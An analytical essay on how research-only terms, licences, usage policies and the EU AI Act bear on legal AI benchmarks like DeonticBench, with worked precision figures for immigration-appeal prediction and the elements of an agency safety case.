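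Anthropic's rules for businesses are harder to dismiss as liability protection. Anthropic tells customers to pay for qualified reviewers and to disclose that they used AI, both of which make Claude less attractive to buy. A company that cared only about liability could just write "use at your own risk." Anthropic also gives up some of its own protection from liability by letting favorable decisions through unreviewed. It seems to have tried to work out where review is worth having.

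A rule can be sincere and still shift blame. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer "remains responsible" for what the customer delivers. Green objects that oversight rules leave the reviewer to take the blame. That objection applies at least as well to a company that designed the model, knows its error rates better than any customer does, and takes no part in the review.

The terms may protect the companies less than they hope. Dela Torre agreed not to treat ChatGPT as a lawyer, but Nippon, which is suing over the costs her filings caused, made no such promise in those chats. A tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's chatbot hasn't agreed to anything with the model company either. Courts will have to decide what the companies owe such people and should give little weight to a disclaimer those people never saw.

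## What a research-only release does and does not prevent

The ethics statement in the DeonticBench paper limits the benchmark to "research and evaluation purposes". It has even less legal force than OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies, because customers agree to those policies and nobody agrees to an ethics statement. Researchers can back up such a statement with a licence, but licences have gaps too.

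### Whom each restriction binds

| Restriction | What it covers | Whom it binds | What can happen to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Whatever the researchers choose to mention | Nobody, legally | Criticism |
| Dataset licence | Copying, changing and sharing the data | Anyone who does something with the data that needs permission | A copyright claim by the publisher |
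| Model licence | A model that people can download and run themselves | Anyone who downloads it or gets a copy on the same terms | A similar claim, though it's unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) |
| Usage policy | A model that a company runs for others | The company's customers | Loss of access |

US statutes and federal agencies' decisions are in the public domain, so a research-only licence can't stop anyone from copying the tax code or the immigration rulings behind DeonticBench. Dou and colleagues can license only what they added, and copyright may cover little of that, because they had language models write the Prolog programs and US copyright law protects only human authors' work.

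The ethics statement does not specify a licence, and the project page by Dou and colleagues shows neither a licence nor the research-only statement. A developer could therefore reach the download link without learning of any restriction. The developer's legal rights depend on the licence, if any, attached to the files. A permissive licence would allow the uses that the statement rules out. If there is no licence, copyright law would be stricter than the statement, because nobody would have general permission to copy the files, even for research.

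Any restriction on DeonticBench's housing tasks would also have to comply with another dataset's licence. The questions come from *HousingQA*, a dataset from RegLab, a Stanford research group. The download page, RegLab's *housing_qa*, lists the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0. It allows any use, including commercial use, as long as people credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms, with no added restrictions. So if the housing tasks count as an adaptation, Dou and colleagues can ask people not to use them in real cases but can't forbid it.

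RegLab's own release has the same mismatch. Its notes rule out using the data to provide legal advice, but its licence permits it. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) also has this mismatch in its release of 12,375 immigration appeal decisions. The notes rule out legal advice, guidance on pending petitions and automated adjudication, but the licence on the annotations, CC BY 4.0, doesn't prohibit any of them.

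Some licences restrict use, but not necessarily the use that worries researchers. Hazy Research's *learned hands housing* contains 4,500 online posts for testing whether a model can recognise a housing problem, under a licence that bars commercial use. A council's housing office could plausibly still use the posts to help sort messages from real tenants, because a non-commercial licence doesn't necessarily limit use to research.

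### The models are already in use

The statement doesn't cover the models that DeonticBench tests, so even if every developer obeyed it, tenants would still ask ChatGPT about evictions and agencies would still buy access to commercial models. Afsharrad notes that the US immigration agency has acknowledged using AI tools in its adjudication process.

In *DAR*, Dou and colleagues call the systems they evaluated "research artifacts". The term fairly describes their experimental set-up, but the models they tested included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were commercial products. They sensibly warn against using such models as autonomous decision-makers, but only the companies' terms and the law can make that warning binding.

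### From a benchmark to real cases

A company could sell a model trained on DeonticBench. Dou and colleagues trained one for research, and their best version scored 55.8 on the hard immigration appeals, little better than guessing. A company that started with a stronger model might do much better. Whether a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it is an open legal question, and outsiders may never learn what data a model was trained on. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites a finding that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, declare their training data in the site's labels.

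A developer could also copy the Prolog programs into a rule engine, which is software that applies encoded rules to new cases. The project page calls the programs "verified", but this mainly means that each one ran and gave the right answer to its own question. People checked only a sample of them. The models had two attempts at each program, so on a yes-or-no question, a program that answered at random would pass

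1 − 0.5² = 75%

of the time. The real programs are surely better than random, but this check can't show by how much. It is much stronger for tax amounts, which are hard to get right by accident.

The programs' design also makes them poorly suited to a rule engine. Dou and colleagues considered translating each statute once into a reusable library, but chose to have the models encode the law again for each case, so that a mistake would affect only that case. That makes sense for a benchmark, but in a rule engine, the program written for a widow with six farm workers might lack a provision that a single father needs.

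A score is the easiest thing to reuse, because no licence stops anyone from repeating a fact. A vendor could truthfully tell a housing authority that the model in its product got 95.5% on a DeonticBench task, without mentioning that the task was about baggage fees. Laws against misleading advertising are a better defence against this than a licence. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

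Researchers sometimes make it easier for people to use their models on real cases. Wind and colleagues released their German tax exam questions with a model trained for German tax law, and put a demonstration of the model online, where a taxpayer could ask about a real return. Two of them list an affiliation with DATEV, a company that makes software for German tax advisers. The model earned 28% of the exam points and the downloadable version earned 23%, while students averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the subject.

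### Whether licence terms survive reuse

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models into about 140,000 projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the model's licence had restrictions that the project's permissive licence dropped. The table shows how often the next product kept the same type of licence.

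| Type of licence | From dataset to model | From model to software |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| AI licences that forbid particular uses | – | 0.4% |

Licences that restrict how a model may be used matter most for legal decisions. One well-known example, OpenRAIL-M, forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, as well as certain uses in immigration and asylum. Almost none of the software that used models with such licences passed the terms on, so developers who reuse it might never see them.

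A project can contain several licences, for its own code and for other people's, so these low rates don't prove that nearly every developer broke the rules. Jewitt and colleagues also found that developers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in software by choosing a different licence, which suggests carelessness more than deliberate violation.

Large organisations are also careless with licences. Permissive licences require little more than keeping the licence text and a copyright notice with the work. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 items that prominent organisations had labelled with such licences, and only seven included both. None of the 249 items from Google and Meta did. When a publisher leaves out the notice, developers who reuse the work can hardly pass it on.

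*Don't Trust the Label* advises publishers to use contracts or gated access, which requires people to get permission before downloading, if they need others to comply.

### The first LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, its first widely used language model, under a licence that barred commercial use. Researchers had to apply for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the model's weights on the online forum 4chan.

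By the middle of March, a programmer had LLaMA running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had trained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600. The team limited its model, Alpaca, to academic research and soon took down the public demonstration, partly because the model made things up. Meta asked websites to remove copies of LLaMA but couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. In July it released a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

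The restriction probably still had some effect, because a company that might be sued had a good reason to wait for Llama 2. A benefits agency is in a similar position, since it has lawyers, a procurement process and a reputation to protect. Research-only terms are therefore more likely to stop an agency than an anonymous hobbyist who puts an eviction helper online.

### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

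The EU AI Act exempts from its duties AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

A European university can therefore test models on DeonticBench without meeting the rules for high-risk systems. A benefits office that tries the same models on live claims can't rely on the exemption, even if it describes the trial as research. Testing the models on closed files, where nobody's benefit is at stake, would probably still count as laboratory work.

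The exemption depends on how a system is used, so a "research only" label doesn't protect an office that uses the system to decide claims. An office that puts a research system to a high-risk use can become its legal provider and have to meet the supplier's duties. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, that will give European agencies a much stronger reason to avoid research models than any ethics statement does.

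### What a 70% score would mean for real appeals

Even without the restrictions, a good benchmark score wouldn't show that a tool is ready for real cases. Suppose a legal-aid charity wants to predict which immigration appeals will succeed, to decide which clients to help. It finds a model that correctly predicts the outcome of 70% of the accepted appeals in DeonticBench and 70% of the dismissed ones, which is close to the best result on the hard cases.

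Dou and colleagues balanced DeonticBench's 242 immigration appeals so that half were accepted and half dismissed. Only 20.1% of the decisions they drew on accepted the appeal. The table shows how the same model would do on 1,000 appeals of each kind.

| Appeals | Model predicts "accepted" | Model predicts "dismissed" |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced set: 500 accepted | 350 | 150 |
| Balanced set: 500 dismissed | 150 | 350 |
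| Real rate: 201 accepted | 141 | 60 |
| Real rate: 799 dismissed | 240 | 559 |

The share of "accepted" predictions that are right is called precision. If a is the share of appeals that are accepted, s the share of those that the model recognises, and t the share of dismissed appeals that it recognises, then

precision = as / (as + (1 − a)(1 − t))

On the balanced set, precision is 70%. At the real rate it is

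(0.201 × 0.7) / (0.201 × 0.7 + 0.799 × 0.3) ≈ 37%

The model is no worse than before, but many more of the appeals are now losing ones, so it wrongly predicts success more often. Nearly two out of three clients with a promising prediction would lose.

A prediction of "dismissed" would be right about 90% of the time, but a charity that turned away every client with that prediction would reject 60 of the 201 people who could have succeeded. The model would also be less accurate overall than predicting "dismissed" every time, which would be right in 80% of cases but wouldn't help identify anyone who could succeed.

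The model's precision can be lower for other kinds of appeal. Afsharrad's collection covers two visa categories, for people of extraordinary ability and people whose work serves the national interest, and 5.4% of its cases ended in a win and 7.9% in a remand. If both count as accepted, as in DeonticBench, the same model's precision falls to about 26%, and only about 11% of its "accepted" predictions would be outright wins. A client who hears "accepted" probably won't expect the case to be sent back.

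The facts in DeonticBench are also tidier than a client's file. Dou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini draft a summary of the facts from the part of each ruling that explains the decision, which people then revised. A second review still found truncated text and hints of the outcome, so the researchers regenerated the summaries and rewrote some of them. The finished summaries average about 11 sentences and, even without hints of the outcome, contain facts that an official had already picked out as relevant.

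The dates could mislead a model too. All 24 appeals from 2025 were accepted, as were 17 of the 19 from 2023. Among the 28 hard cases, a rule that predicts "dismissed" for 2022 and "accepted" for every other year gets 21 right, or 75%, without considering any law. That rule was derived from the answers, so its score is not evidence against the models that Dou and colleagues tested. But in the cases left over for training, every appeal from 2023 and 2025 was accepted. If the facts reveal the year, a model trained on those cases could learn to rely on the year and then fail on real appeals.

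### What a safety case would need

A benchmark score can be one piece of evidence in a safety case. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways, oil rigs and nuclear plants, breaking the main claim about safety into smaller ones and giving evidence for each.

Suppose an unemployment agency wants a model to draft decisions on claims from people who quit their jobs. The agency's main argument might be that wrong decisions will do no more harm than when caseworkers work alone. To support that, it would need to establish everything in the table.

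| Part of the case | What the agency must show | Suitable evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | The model drafts decisions only on claims from people who quit | Software that sends all other claims to a person | Staff paste in misconduct claims during a busy week |
| Error rates on real cases | Wrong refusals and wrong approvals each stay below a stated limit | Closed claims in their natural mix, which experienced adjudicators decide again without seeing the draft | Test claims with tidy facts or an artificial balance |
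| Tests with its own reviewers | Caseworkers correct more harm than they add | Known errors planted in closed files, at a normal workload | Volunteers with no backlog |
| Monitoring | The agency would notice if errors increased | Random audits, and refusal rates for different groups of claimants | A change in the law or the model |
| Correction | People who were wrongly refused get their money, even if they never appeal | A way to find every claim with the same mistake, and the power to reopen it | The agency fixes only the cases that claimants appeal |

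DeonticBench could contribute a little to the second row, mainly by ruling out bad models early. It is too small to do more, even for immigration appeals. If a model got all 28 of the hard ones right, its true error rate on similar cases could still be about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

1 − 0.05^(1/28) ≈ 10%

A perfect score on all 242 would bring that limit down to about 1.2%, but only for cases like the ones in the set.

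The agency would also have to repeat its tests whenever the model changed, because a newer model isn't always better at a particular task. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did better than its successor, GPT-5.2, on the hard tax, immigration and housing tasks. Vendors sometimes retire old models, so the agency should insist on enough notice to test the replacement.

The correction row is easy to neglect because an agency can finish everything else before launch. If the model misreads a rule about pay cuts, the agency needs to find every claimant affected. It can do so only if it has recorded which model version drafted each decision and which rule the draft relied on.

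A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. An agency that has already paid for a model could easily make the same assumption. It could guard against this by having someone outside the project try to refute the case, and by deciding in advance which results would make it abandon the tool.

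### What restriction costs

Research-only terms mostly restrain people who take them seriously. A legal-aid charity with a cautious board may drop a useful project after reading "not for operational decision-making", while a less careful company ignores the wording and goes ahead with its own. The charity's clients then have to use a general chatbot or go without a tool.

The loss is fairly small for DeonticBench. The statement allows evaluation, so a charity can test models on the housing questions before choosing one for its helpline. The charity can also get the underlying material elsewhere, because RegLab took the questions from the Legal Services Corporation's eviction law database and the statutes are public. The loss would be greater for a trained model or a well-tested set of encoded rules, which a charity couldn't afford to rebuild.

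Gated access also limits who can find mistakes. Because the DeonticBench programs were open to inspection, Xiao and Cai could discover that one had counted Alice's father twice. Fewer people would look if each had to apply first. Gating makes more sense for data about identifiable claimants, because wider access could harm them.

Researchers can also warn users about a dataset's limits without restricting its use. The reason RegLab's notes give for not using its data for legal advice is that the questions and statutes are accurate only as of 2021. A charity that reads this knows to update the statutes before relying on the answers. Dou and colleagues could add similar notes to DeonticBench, explaining how they checked the programs and balanced the appeals, and that "accepted" includes remands.
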